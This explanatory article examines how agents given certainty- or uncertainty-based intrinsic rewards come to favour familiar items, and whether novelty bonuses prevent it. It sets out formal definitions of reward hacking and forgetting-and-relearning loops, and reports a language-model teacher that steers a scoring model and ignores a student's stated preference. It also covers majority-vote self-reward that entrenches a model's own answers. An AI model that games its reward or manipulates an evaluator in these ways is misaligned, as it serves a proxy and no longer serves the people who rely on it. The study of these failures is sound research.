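# How agents rewarded for reducing uncertainty come to favour familiar items, and how well novelty bonuses prevent it

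## What is an uncertainty-based reward, and when is it being gamed?

An uncertainty-based reward is a score that a learning program computes from how sure it is about something, rather than from how well it does a task. Programmers use such rewards mainly to get a program to explore. With some versions, however, the program can earn the score by going back to things it already predicts well, and then it learns little. Whether that counts as gaming the reward depends on what the designer wanted from the program.

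### Reinforcement learning and rare rewards

These rewards are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with a final reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that gets there in 15 steps collects 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps collects 0.84. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward matters.

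Rewards for the task itself, known as *extrinsic* rewards, are often too rare to learn from. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a common test case, the agent moves between rooms picking up keys and torches, and gets a reward only when it finds an object or reaches the exit of a room. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019) explain in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that an agent that explores by mixing in random actions almost never completes the long sequence needed to get a reward it can learn from.

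The designer could add hints by hand, but good hints are hard to write. Rewarding a robot for each step along the shortest path requires already knowing that path, which is what the robot was supposed to find. Hints can also reward the wrong behaviour. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent given an extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

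An *intrinsic* reward avoids the need for hints, because the agent computes it from its own predictions, beliefs or history. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, add that such a reward ignores what the agent's observations mean, so a drive towards surprising situations of any sort is intrinsic, unlike a drive towards food. An extrinsic reward function stays fixed while the agent learns, but an intrinsic one depends on the agent's past, so the same room can give a large reward on the first visit and almost none on the hundredth.

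### Measuring uncertainty

The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If an agent gives the possible outcomes the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy of its belief in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

Even odds between two outcomes give 1 bit. A 90/10 belief gives 0.47 bits, a 99/1 belief 0.08, and complete certainty 0. (Some authors, Oudeyer and Kaplan among them, take natural logarithms, which rescales every value by the same constant.)

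Entropy measures how concentrated a belief is, not whether it is true. An agent that is 99% sure of a wrong answer has the same entropy, 0.08 bits, as one that is 99% sure of the right answer. Evidence can also raise entropy. A surprising observation that moves an agent from 90/10 back to 50/50 adds 0.53 bits, even if the agent was too confident before and is now better off. But averaged over the observations a consistent agent expects, entropy cannot rise. Aubret and colleagues call this average fall by its standard name, mutual information. It is also the expected information gain that some exploring agents maximise.

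More data can remove only some kinds of uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates this with a coin that someone has just handed you. You do not know whether the coin is biased, but a thousand flips would largely settle that, so this uncertainty is *reducible*, or epistemic. You would still not know how the next flip will land, because the randomness of the flip is *irreducible*, or aleatoric.

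Suppose a coin lands on one side 90% of the time, but you have no idea which side. Your forecast for the next flip is 50/50, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Once you learn which side the coin favours, your forecast becomes 90/10 and 0.47 bits remain. So 0.53 bits of the original uncertainty were reducible, and the other 0.47 were not. Someone with a coin they know is fair would also forecast 50/50, but their whole bit is irreducible, so the forecast alone doesn't show how much of the uncertainty can be reduced.

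*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the standard form of this distinction, in which epistemic uncertainty is the reducible part of the total. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that the standard form omits which data the learner can get. In its counterexample, the training data carry no information about a hidden fact, however many samples the learner draws, but one observation from elsewhere would reveal it. This matters especially for an agent that chooses its own data. If it keeps returning to the same few items, it stays ignorant of everything else, even if looking elsewhere would easily fix that.

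### Four kinds of intrinsic reward

Below, $H_t$ is the entropy of the agent's belief about the chosen item before it acts, $H_{t+1}$ is the entropy afterwards, and $C$ is a positive constant. The last three formulas follow Oudeyer and Kaplan, except that the final one uses a simple count instead of their probability estimate.

- Certainty: $r_t = -H_{t+1}$. The agent earns more the surer it is after its choice, whatever it knew before.
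- Reduction of uncertainty: $r_t = H_t - H_{t+1}$. The agent earns the fall in entropy that the choice brought about.
- Prediction error, or surprise: $r_t = C \cdot E_t$, where $E_t$ is the distance between what the agent predicted and what happened.
- Novelty by count: $r_t = C \cdot (1 - N_t/t)$, where $N_t$ is the number of times the agent has met the item in $t$ steps. Where exact repeats are rare, an estimate called a pseudo-count can replace $N_t$.

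A small example shows how much these differ. An agent can look at one of two yes/no questions. It has seen the old question in 90 of its last 100 steps, and another look leaves its belief at 99/1. It has seen the new question once, and another look will move its belief from 50/50 to 90/10. Here $C = 1$, and the prediction error is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong.

| Reward | Old question | New question |
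|---|---|---|
| Certainty | −0.08 | −0.47 |
| Reduction of uncertainty | 0 | 0.53 |
| Prediction error | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Novelty by count | 0.10 | 0.99 |

Only the certainty reward is higher for the old question, because **it is defined to rise as prediction error falls**. When the agent makes single predictions and keeps no full probability distribution, the natural certainty reward is $C/E_t$, which divides by the prediction error where the prediction-error reward multiplies by it. Oudeyer and Kaplan list this reward as "familiarity motivation" and call it a "slight mathematical variation" on the reward for novelty. They count it as intrinsic but note that it will typically not push an agent to explore. To know what an agent rewarded "for uncertainty" or "for curiosity" will look for, we therefore need to know whether its reward rises or falls with uncertainty.

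More recent groupings of intrinsic rewards have no separate category for familiarity alone. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic rewards and sorts them into curiosity (prediction error, uncertainty and learning progress), entropy, and competency (rewards for actions with reliably distinguishable outcomes). "Entropy" here means the spread of the states an agent visits, which these rewards increase. It could be confused with the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which a certainty reward decreases.

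### Proxies and gaming

Designers usually reward certainty because they want an agent that has learned something, and certainty is easier to measure than learning. This makes certainty a *proxy reward*, a measurable number that stands in for the real aim. *Reward gaming*, also called reward hacking, means raising the proxy while the intended result stays flat or gets worse. An agent can do this through ordinary choices, without tampering with its sensors or its score.

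Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total discounted reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ for the same total under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

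$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, at least one change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, no change of policy has this effect. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, switching from cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen to cleaning just the attic raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

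For the two questions in the table, let the true reward be the number of bits the agent learns. An agent that always takes the old question gets a certainty reward of −0.08 per step and learns nothing. An agent that takes new questions gets −0.47 and learns 0.53 bits each time. Switching from new questions to the old one therefore raises the certainty reward and lowers the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable under the definition. This result depends on the set of policies. If a teacher sets the questions and the agent can only answer them, neither policy is available and the agent can't game the reward this way.

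The formal definition requires the true reward to be strictly lower under one policy than under another, not to fall over time. An agent that idles on the old question therefore meets this requirement even though it forgets nothing, because it ends up knowing less than it would have under the other policy.

Hackability is a very easy condition to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the set of policies contains every stochastic policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Nearly any certainty reward is then hackable with respect to nearly any aim, so hackability alone is weak evidence of trouble. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. They also cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxies and saw actual hacking in 5 of 9 settings. *A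 Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that hackability leaves open whether the policy an agent ends up with does good or harm.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a narrower test. It starts from a *base policy*, an ordinary way of behaving that the designer has in mind. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy meets. Average speed, for example, is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive the way they normally do. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy gets. A reward that opposed the true one would fail the first condition, so poor results from optimising it would be due to a wrong choice of reward rather than hacking.

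This test seems closer to what goes wrong with certainty. Suppose a learner repeatedly works through a list of 100 foreign words in order, aiming for a good score on the whole list. Its certainty about the current word and its overall score rise together, so certainty is a reasonable proxy for the score. If the learner instead picks its own words and is rewarded only for certainty, it can settle on a handful it knows well. Its certainty then stays near the maximum, while its overall score stalls below what working through the list in order would have produced. Certainty and the score were correlated only while the order of the list determined the next word, rather than the learner.

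### Familiarity is gaming only relative to an aim

Both definitions take the true reward as given, but with intrinsic rewards, often nobody has specified one. Keller and colleagues propose that intrinsic motivation should build a world model, a predictor of what actions lead to, that helps with later tasks. They treat the variety of states an agent visits as a useful proxy that does not by itself specify what the agent should learn. In their experiments, many of the entropy and competency rewards that beat random exploration on simulated body-control tasks gave no benefit in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting.

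Favouring familiar items can be the right choice, depending on the learner's aim. Suppose a learner has two words left to study. The common word makes up 90% of the occurrences it will meet, and it gets that word right 90% of the time. The rare word makes up the other 10%, and it gets that word right 50% of the time. One study session would raise its accuracy to 99% on the common word or to 90% on the rare one. If the aim is to read ordinary text, studying the common word is better, because it adds 8.1 percentage points to overall accuracy, compared with 4 for the rare word. If the aim is to do well on a vocabulary test that weights both words equally, studying the rare word is better, because it adds 20 points, compared with 4.5 for the common word.

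Even for the reader of ordinary text, this holds only for a while. Once the common word reaches 99%, a session that lifts it to 99.9% adds 0.8 points, while a session on the rare word adds 4. The certainty reward is still higher for the common word (−0.01 against −0.47), so an agent that follows this reward keeps choosing the common word and is gaming the reward from that session on.

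## Why can such a reward favour familiar items?

A certainty reward favours familiar items because it rewards the agent again for what it already knew. An uncertainty-reduction reward normally favours new items, but it can favour familiar ones if the agent forgets, if the reward gives common items more weight, or if the agent can influence the belief used to calculate its score.

### Paying again for old knowledge

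We can extend the constructed example of the old and new questions to a learner that picks one item per turn from a long list. One common item is at 99/1, and we assume for now that further looks leave it there. All the others are new and start at 50/50. A first look at a new item suggests the right answer 90% of the time, so it moves that item to 90/10.

Adding one bit to the certainty reward makes it $1 - H_{t+1}$, which is never negative. The learner then receives 0.92 a turn for looking at the common item and 0.53 for looking at a new one. Over ten turns, staying with the common item gives a total reward of 9.2 but teaches the learner nothing, while looking at ten new items gives 5.3 and teaches it 5.3 bits.

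Splitting the reward into two parts shows where the extra pay comes from:

$$1 - H_{t+1} = (1 - H_t) + (H_t - H_{t+1}).$$

The first bracket is what the learner knew before it looked, and the second is what it learned by looking. These are 0.92 and 0 for the common item, and 0 and 0.53 for a new item. The learner receives the 0.92 again on every turn.

A certainty reward favours the familiar item whenever a look would leave the learner less uncertain about that item than about the new one. If a look always gave the right answer, one look at a new item would move the learner's belief to 100/0 and earn a reward of 1, so the learner would prefer it to the familiar one. But looking at that same item would also earn 1 on every later turn, so the learner would have no reason to look at any others.

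The learner can come to favour one item even when all of them start out new. Suppose it has looked at one item once. A second look at that item leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty on average, so the average reward is 0.74. A first look at another item gives an average reward of only 0.53.

The uncertainty-reduction reward keeps only the second bracketed term. The common item now gives no reward, while ten new items still give 5.3. The common item has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty left, so even if further looks could resolve it completely, they would give only that much reward in total.

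Staying with the common item is a fault if the aim is to learn, but it is the correct choice if the learner only has to answer one question of its choosing correctly each turn.

### What another look is worth to a perfect learner

A perfect Bayesian learner, one that applies Bayes' rule exactly and never forgets, would not stay at exactly 99/1. About 89% of the time, a look at the common item agrees with what the learner believes and moves it to 99.9/0.1. The other 11% of the time, the look disagrees and moves it to 92/8. The expected information gain averages over both cases. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it in a form that the learner can calculate before it looks:

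$$\text{expected gain} = H(\text{result of the look}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{result of the look, given the true answer})\big].$$

The first term is the learner's total uncertainty about what the look will show, and the second is the irreducible part. In the example, looks are wrong 10% of the time, so the irreducible part is always 0.469 bits.

| Belief before the look | Forecast of the look | Entropy of the forecast | Expected gain |
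|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| 90/10 | 82/18 | 0.680 | 0.211 |
| 99/1 | 89.2/10.8 | 0.494 | 0.025 |
| 100/0 | 90/10 | 0.469 | 0 |

Once the learner is certain of an item, only noise makes its next observation of that item unpredictable, so the two terms are equal and the expected gain is zero. The expected gain is never negative, so any item the learner can still learn about has a higher expected gain than one it already knows. A perfect Bayesian learner rewarded for expected information gain therefore has no reason to revisit a known item for its own sake, although it might pass through a known place on the way to an unknown one.

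Caron and colleagues prove more generally that the gain tends to zero as data accumulate. Their proof requires that the learner's starting beliefs do not rule out the truth, and that data can distinguish the truth from the alternatives. Noise alone doesn't sustain the reward either. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that an information-seeking Bayesian agent does not treat noise as information.

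Some returns are useful, though. An item at 90/10 still offers 0.21 bits, so a learner that has run out of new items should go back to those it has seen only once. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that repeated visits let an agent check whether an outcome is consistent, and keep the agent at the edge of the area it has explored. Designers therefore often use intrinsic rewards that shrink over several visits instead of dropping to zero after the first.

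The 0.025 bits for the common item is an average of a likely fall in entropy and an unlikely rise. A look that agrees lowers the item's entropy by 0.07 bits, and one that disagrees raises it by 0.33 bits. A reward that counted only the falls would average 0.061 bits, more than twice as much.

### Forgetting and relearning

A designer might well want to ignore rises in uncertainty, because it seems wrong to penalise an agent for discovering that it was overconfident. The usual way is to *clip* the reward at zero, making it $\max(0,\, H_t - H_{t+1})$.

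This reward can stop favouring new items if the learner forgets. If its belief about an item slips from 90/10 back to 50/50 between looks, the next look restores it to 90/10 and gives another 0.53 of reward. Ten such looks give 5.3, as much as looking at ten new items, but the learner ends up knowing only one item.

Relearning can give more reward than learning, because it is often quicker. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) reports that an agent trained to obtain items in the game Minecraft recovered forgotten skills quickly because much of the ability was still latent in its network. If one look could bring a forgotten item back from 50/50 to 99/1, the reward would be 0.92, compared with 0.53 for a new item. A clipped reward favours relearning when one look at a forgotten item removes more entropy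 than one look at a new item. It also favours relearning when no new items are left, because relearning is then the only source of reward.

An early bicycle-riding agent got into the same sort of loop in physical space. Its designers, Randløv and Alstrøm, rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it drove in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). In Klassen's simplified version, every step subtracts 1 from the total reward, and a step in the right direction also adds 3. A step forward and a step back then add 1 in total, so the agent can accumulate reward indefinitely without reaching the goal. If the step back also subtracts an extra 3, the same two steps reduce the total by 2.

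Without clipping, gains and losses of certainty cancel in the same way. Let $H_t$ now be the learner's total entropy over all items. Every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (H_t - H_{t+1}) = H_0 - H_T .$$

The total reward for an item depends only on the learner's knowledge of it at the start and at the end. Learning the item adds 0.53, forgetting it subtracts 0.53, and relearning it adds 0.53 again. However many times the learner repeats this, the total is 0.53 if it currently knows the item and 0 if it does not.

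Under discounting, learning an item and then forgetting it earns a small net reward, because the loss comes later than the gain. With $\gamma = 0.99$, forgetting the item one turn after learning it leaves a net reward of about 0.005, while keeping it earns 0.53, so the loop still isn't worthwhile. (Potential-based shaping, which multiplies the new score by $\gamma$ before subtracting the old one, removes this small net reward.) In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) rearrange the discounted sum into a weighted average of what the agent knows at each step, minus what it knew at the start. Any turn the agent spends without knowing the item lowers that average.

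The gains from relearning an item cancel out the losses from forgetting it only if the reward includes those losses. Many versions compare the chosen item's entropy just before and just after the learner looks at it. If the learner forgets an item while looking at others, that loss is never subtracted from its reward. It can then be rewarded repeatedly for relearning the same item, as it can when negative rewards are clipped to zero.

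Information gain has the same weakness when the agent computes it as a divergence. *VIME* (2016) describes this version, which rewards the agent at each step for how far its new belief has diverged from the old one. A divergence is never negative. This does no harm if the learner has perfect memory, because the expected divergence then equals the expected fall in entropy. But a learner that forgets receives a reward of 0.53 each time it relearns, with no negative reward to offset it.

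Rewards for any change in belief, whether towards certainty or away from it, do not cancel. One such reward adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities. It gives 0.8 when an item goes from 50/50 to 90/10 and another 0.8 when the item goes back. Even without forgetting, this reward can favour learning less. In an example from Viteri and colleagues, one action reveals four random bits at once, and another reveals only three of them, one at a time. Before discounting, information gain gives 4 for the first action and 3 for the second, while the absolute-change reward gives 1.875 and 3.

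Forgetting is a problem in agents with neural networks even when they have no incentive to forget. *Never Forget* (2019) tracked where on a game map one agent's curiosity module, which rewards prediction error, gave its rewards. In two later stretches of training, the rewards for paths the agent had already visited suddenly rose, apparently because the module had forgotten those paths and treated them as new. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) suggests that researchers usually overlook this forgetting because standard training restarts every episode from the same place, which keeps refreshing the same memories.

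Returning to a forgotten item serves the aim if the agent needs the item and did not cause itself to forget it. In the Minecraft experiment, a *curriculum*, a rule for choosing what to practise, selected which of 107 items the agent had to obtain. One version favoured items on which the agent's success rate had recently improved. When the agent got better at finding saplings, for instance, the curriculum selected them more often. The agent then spent more time on the surface, improved at other surface items, and forgot how to get the ones underground. Only 24 of the 107 items were on the surface, so the number it could obtain fell sharply, and the curriculum took 1,000 to 2,000 training steps to start selecting underground items again.

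A second version counted drops in success as well as improvements. It returned to items as soon as success on them began to drop, and this occasional practice was enough to prevent the cycles. In *CURIOUS* (2018), an agent that chose tasks by its learning progress similarly returned to a skill it had begun to lose.

Counting drops worked in Minecraft partly because the curriculum was a fixed rule that was not being trained to collect reward. An agent that was rewarded for drops as well as gains, and could cause its own forgetting, could earn reward twice per cycle, once for forgetting and once for relearning.

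Kanitscheider and colleagues prevented a related loop in a different way. Their agent received a bonus for collecting items and could have earned it repeatedly by dropping an item and picking it up again, so they gave the bonus only when the agent held more of that item than at any earlier point in the episode. The equivalent for uncertainty would be to reward the agent only when an item's entropy reaches a new low. This would prevent the loop, but it would also fail to reward relearning that the agent needs.

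Revisits also reduce uncertainty when the items change. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which an agent chooses one of several quantities to observe, some of which drift over time without notice. An estimate that was accurate a thousand steps ago may now be wrong, so the agent should check each quantity from time to time. A perfect learner would become less certain about quantities it had not observed lately, and it would gain new information by returning to them.

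### Weighting items by how common they are

So far, the reward for removing a bit of uncertainty has been the same for every item. A designer may instead want to reduce the learner's uncertainty in an average encounter, and so multiply each item's entropy by how often the item comes up. Removing 0.1 bits from an item with frequency 0.5 then earns a reward of 0.05, while removing a full bit from an item with frequency 0.01 earns only 0.01.

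If $f$ is an item's frequency and $\Delta$ the entropy that a look removes, the reward favours the common item when

$$f_{\text{common}}\,\Delta_{\text{common}} > f_{\text{new}}\,\Delta_{\text{new}} .$$

In this example, the common item appears 50 times as often as the new one, which offers only 10 times as many bits each time, so the agent earns more reward in total from the common item.

The reward can also favour an item that the learner already predicts at 99/1. Suppose the common item in the running example has a frequency of 0.5 and a new item has a frequency of 0.01. Another look at the common item gives an average reward of 0.012, while a look at the new one gives 0.005. But if the look at the common item agrees with what the learner believes, the prediction for that item moves to 99.9/0.1. The next look at it then gives only 0.0014, which is less than the new item gives. As long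 as the frequencies are fixed, weighting by frequency delays looks at new items but doesn't prevent them permanently.

This delay suits the reader of ordinary text in the vocabulary example, but it is a fault if every item matters equally. Linke and colleagues, for example, score their agent on its average error over all the quantities, equally weighted, so a frequency-weighted reward would train it for the wrong objective. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable imbalance in training chatbots. When some groups of users make up most of the data, the chatbot tends to learn what suits the majority, which discourages it from exploring what smaller groups prefer.

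Weighting becomes a much worse problem if the frequencies come from the learner's own choices. Suppose the learner spends half its turns on the common item, with 0.08 bits of uncertainty, and half on items it knows nothing about, with 1 bit each. Its average uncertainty per turn is 0.54 bits. If it then spends 90% of its turns on the common item, the average falls to 0.17. A reward for reducing this average would give it 0.37 bits for the change, even though it has learned nothing. The designer can prevent this by fixing the frequencies in advance, or by measuring them on data that the learner did not select.

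### Influencing the belief behind the score

An agent can also lower uncertainty by making the world more predictable. Suppose each item in the example is a box containing a red or a blue ball, and the learner can either look into a box or replace its ball with a red one. Looking gives a reward of 0.53 bits. Replacing the ball gives a full bit, because the learner goes from 50/50 between the colours to certain that the ball is red. Even a reward for reducing uncertainty therefore favours filling every box with a colour the learner can already predict. The learner then has accurate beliefs about the boxes without ever finding out what they originally contained.

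The reward favours changing a fact over finding it out whenever the change removes more entropy. Whether that is a fault depends on what the designer wanted to know or achieve. A warehouse robot that always returns tools to the same shelf makes the world more predictable, which its owner probably wants. A robot meant to record where workers prefer to keep their tools would ruin its data by doing the same.

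Sometimes the reward depends on how certain a separate program is, and the agent can influence that program instead of the world. Wan and colleagues trained a language model to teach simulated students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. A second model read the conversation and estimated which type the student was. One version of the reward rewarded the teacher when this estimate had low entropy, whether or not it was correct. In a sample conversation, the student says they love stories and games. The teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning "too" and spends the rest of the lesson on experiments.

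Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and interpret it as an attempt to make the second model infer that the student is of one particular type. They attribute much of it to the task reward, which ignored the student's type, and they saw similar behaviour in a teacher without any intrinsic reward. The entropy reward did not correct it, because a confident wrong estimate receives as much reward as a confident right one.

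An agent can gain in this way only if the scorer wrongly treats the agent's own behaviour as evidence about the hidden fact. An exact Bayesian scorer would not do this. In the calculations of Viteri and colleagues, the probabilities of the agent's own actions cancel out of the belief update, because the agent follows the same rule whatever the hidden fact is. Likewise, such a scorer could learn about a student only from the student's reply, not from a teacher's remark about hands-on learning.

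Exact updating does not help with the boxes, because the learner's belief that they all contain red balls is true. To remove the incentive to change what is in the boxes, the designer would have to reward information about something the learner cannot change, such as which ball was in each box at the start.

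## What have agents rewarded for certainty done in practice?

In simulated worlds full of disturbances, agents rewarded for certainty have learned useful skills, because only skilled behaviour kept their surroundings predictable. Language models rewarded for confidence in their own answers have mostly improved at first and then got worse, giving answers that were shorter, more repetitive or more often wrong. The reward favoured whatever the agent could already predict, so the outcome depended on whether that served the designer's aim.

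### The dark-room objection

Predictive processing theories hold that the brain's core aim is to minimise errors in its predictions about experience. Critics object that a creature with this aim should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing would contradict its predictions. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) describes this as a way of hacking the aim.

Friston, Thornton and Clark answered the objection in 2012 by arguing that surprise depends on what the creature expects, and *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* restates their answer. If $m$ is the creature's model of its world, the surprise of an observation $s$ is $-\log_2 p(s \mid m)$ bits. For example, an animal with a built-in expectation of light and sound might give each of sixteen everyday scenes a probability of 6%, and darkness and silence 0.1%. An everyday scene then carries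 about 4 bits of surprise and the dark room about 10, so the animal should leave. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* remarks that a bat might stay, because it expects different things.

This answer works only if the animal keeps its expectations while it is in the room. An animal that updated its model to match its surroundings would soon expect darkness, and the room would then hardly surprise it. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark appeal to innate, high-precision predictions, such as those about the state of the body. A hungry animal in the dark room keeps predicting a full stomach, and it can make that prediction come true only by going out to eat.

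Sun and Firestone doubt that such predictions account for everything people do. People dance, ride rollercoasters, give to charity and sometimes seek out surprise for its own sake. Klein agrees with them about motivation, and adds that a theory can fit all of a creature's behaviour and still be wrong about how the brain produces it.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) give another reply in *Curious Inferences*. They argue that a creature minimising its long-term prediction error should explore now, because what it learns will improve its later predictions. Their argument relies on *expected free energy*, a quantity that favours actions that bring information. Without it, even a creature that plans far ahead has no reason to leave a room that will stay perfectly predictable.

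These replies rely on features that a machine has only if its designer adds them. By default, a program rewarded only for predictable observations has no innate expectation of a full stomach and gets no reward for gaining information.

### Surprise-minimising agents in unstable worlds

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents on something close to the bare reward. At each step the agent receives

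$$r_t = \log p_{t-1}(s_t),$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is its estimate of how likely each state is, given the states it has met so far in the current episode. If the estimate is a simple frequency, a state that made up 90% of the episode so far gives a reward of −0.15 bits, and one that made up 1% gives −6.6. The agent also observes its current estimate, so it can plan for how its choices will change what counts as familiar later on. The estimate starts afresh in every episode.

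An agent maximises this reward by minimising the entropy of the states it visits. In a world where nothing moves by itself, it could do this by standing still. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that in static environments their method "may trivially find low entropy policies".

They therefore chose environments that change no matter what the agent does. In the game *Tetris*, pieces keep falling and pile up in new patterns unless the player clears them, so keeping the board orderly takes skill. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent rewarded for certainty played without dying and did as well as an agent rewarded directly for staying alive. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles, and their scores fell over time.

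The surprise-minimising agent also learned to dodge fireballs in two scenarios based on the shooting game *Doom*. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, while novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off, which produced more varied falls.

Berseth and colleagues also measured how unstable each environment was by comparing trained agents with one that acted at random. In *Tetris*, the entropy of the surprise-minimising agent's states was 11.9 below the random agent's, while a novelty-seeking agent's was only 1.5 above it. Random play was already about as disorderly as possible, so the challenge was to create order. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, the figures were 2.9 below and 17.2 above, so random play was already fairly orderly. Most of the Atari games they measured were more like *Berzerk* than *Tetris*, and they expected their surprise-minimising method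 to do poorly on them.

These results show that rewarding certainty can produce skill in environments chosen because it takes skill to keep them predictable. They are weak evidence about other environments. Berseth and colleagues note that whether familiarity serves the aim also depends on what the agent can see. An agent whose observations left out the fireballs would have no reason to dodge them.

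Even in suitable environments, the agent sometimes failed to reach the most predictable place. In one maze, enemies chase the agent, and a safe room lies behind doors whose positions change every episode. To reach the room, the agent must accept more surprise at first to have much less later. It did not explore enough to find the room until Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for rarely visited states, after which it learned to search for the doors. A novelty bonus also improved the humanoid's walking on a treadmill, but it did not help at the cliff, where the agent already did well.

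A small reward for certainty can also support an ordinary task reward. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) describes a simulated energy-management task in which the certainty reward had a weight of 0.12. Energy use became steadier than with the task reward alone. Steady use was one of the designers' aims, so the familiar outcome was again one they wanted.

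### A robot with its curiosity switched on and off

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, built an agent along the lines of the reply from Seth and colleagues. The part of the program that predicts the robot's sensations learns to reduce its errors, while the part that chooses actions receives a reward for information gain. The robot therefore keeps looking for things it does not yet predict well.

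The simulated robot has two wheels and an arm, and it follows commands such as "push left red pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 possible commands. Tinker and colleagues trained it on 60 of them and tested it on the other 120. After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with the full curiosity reward succeeded on 85.1% of the untrained commands, and robots without it on 41%. With twice as much training, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8%, so curiosity mainly made learning faster.

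The robots without curiosity were still rewarded for obeying commands and for varied movement, but not for being certain, so the experiment does not test a certainty reward. It shows what an agent can lose when it gets no reward for gaining information. An agent rewarded for avoiding information might do worse still, but Tinker and colleagues did not train one.

### Language models that vote on their own answers

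Researchers have tested certainty rewards most thoroughly in language models. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each from a probability distribution, so a designer can measure how certain the model is about its output. Designers usually train these models on mathematics by rewarding answers that match known solutions, which are expensive. Rewarding confidence doesn't require known solutions.

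*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares several such rewards. The simplest to analyse is the *majority vote*, in which the model answers the same question several times. If five attempts end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9, the five that gave 12 receive a reward of 1 and the others 0, whether or not 12 is correct. The "majority" is the most common answer, even if it has far less than half the votes.

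Here the familiar item is an answer that the model already tends to give, and the reward makes it more likely. To see by how much, let $p$ be the current probability of the majority answer and $q$ its probability after an update. Training raises the expected reward, which is $q$, but subtracts a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model. The update therefore aims for the $q$ that maximises

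$$q - \beta\left[q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right].$$

The bracket is the divergence between the new probabilities and the old. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

Each full update thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Solving for $q$ gives the formula of He and colleagues:

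$$q = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% can rise to at most 64% after one round, 83% after two and 93% after three. In practice it rises less, because each round takes only part of the step. He and colleagues call this effect *sharpening*. The formula has no term for whether the answer is correct.

### What the theorem assumes

He and colleagues prove that repeated updates push $p$ towards 1. In the limit, the model gives only the answer that was most common at the start. The proof needs two assumptions:

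- The most common answer stays the same in every round. This is safer when the model makes many attempts per question. With eight attempts, an answer at 40% can easily lose the vote to one at 35%.
- Every update makes real progress. The theorem as stated asks only that $p$ rise each time, but the proof uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to $q$.

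They checked both on four mathematics problems, training on one problem at a time with 1,024 attempts per step. On each problem, the answer that was most common at the start remained so throughout, and its share of the attempts rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps.

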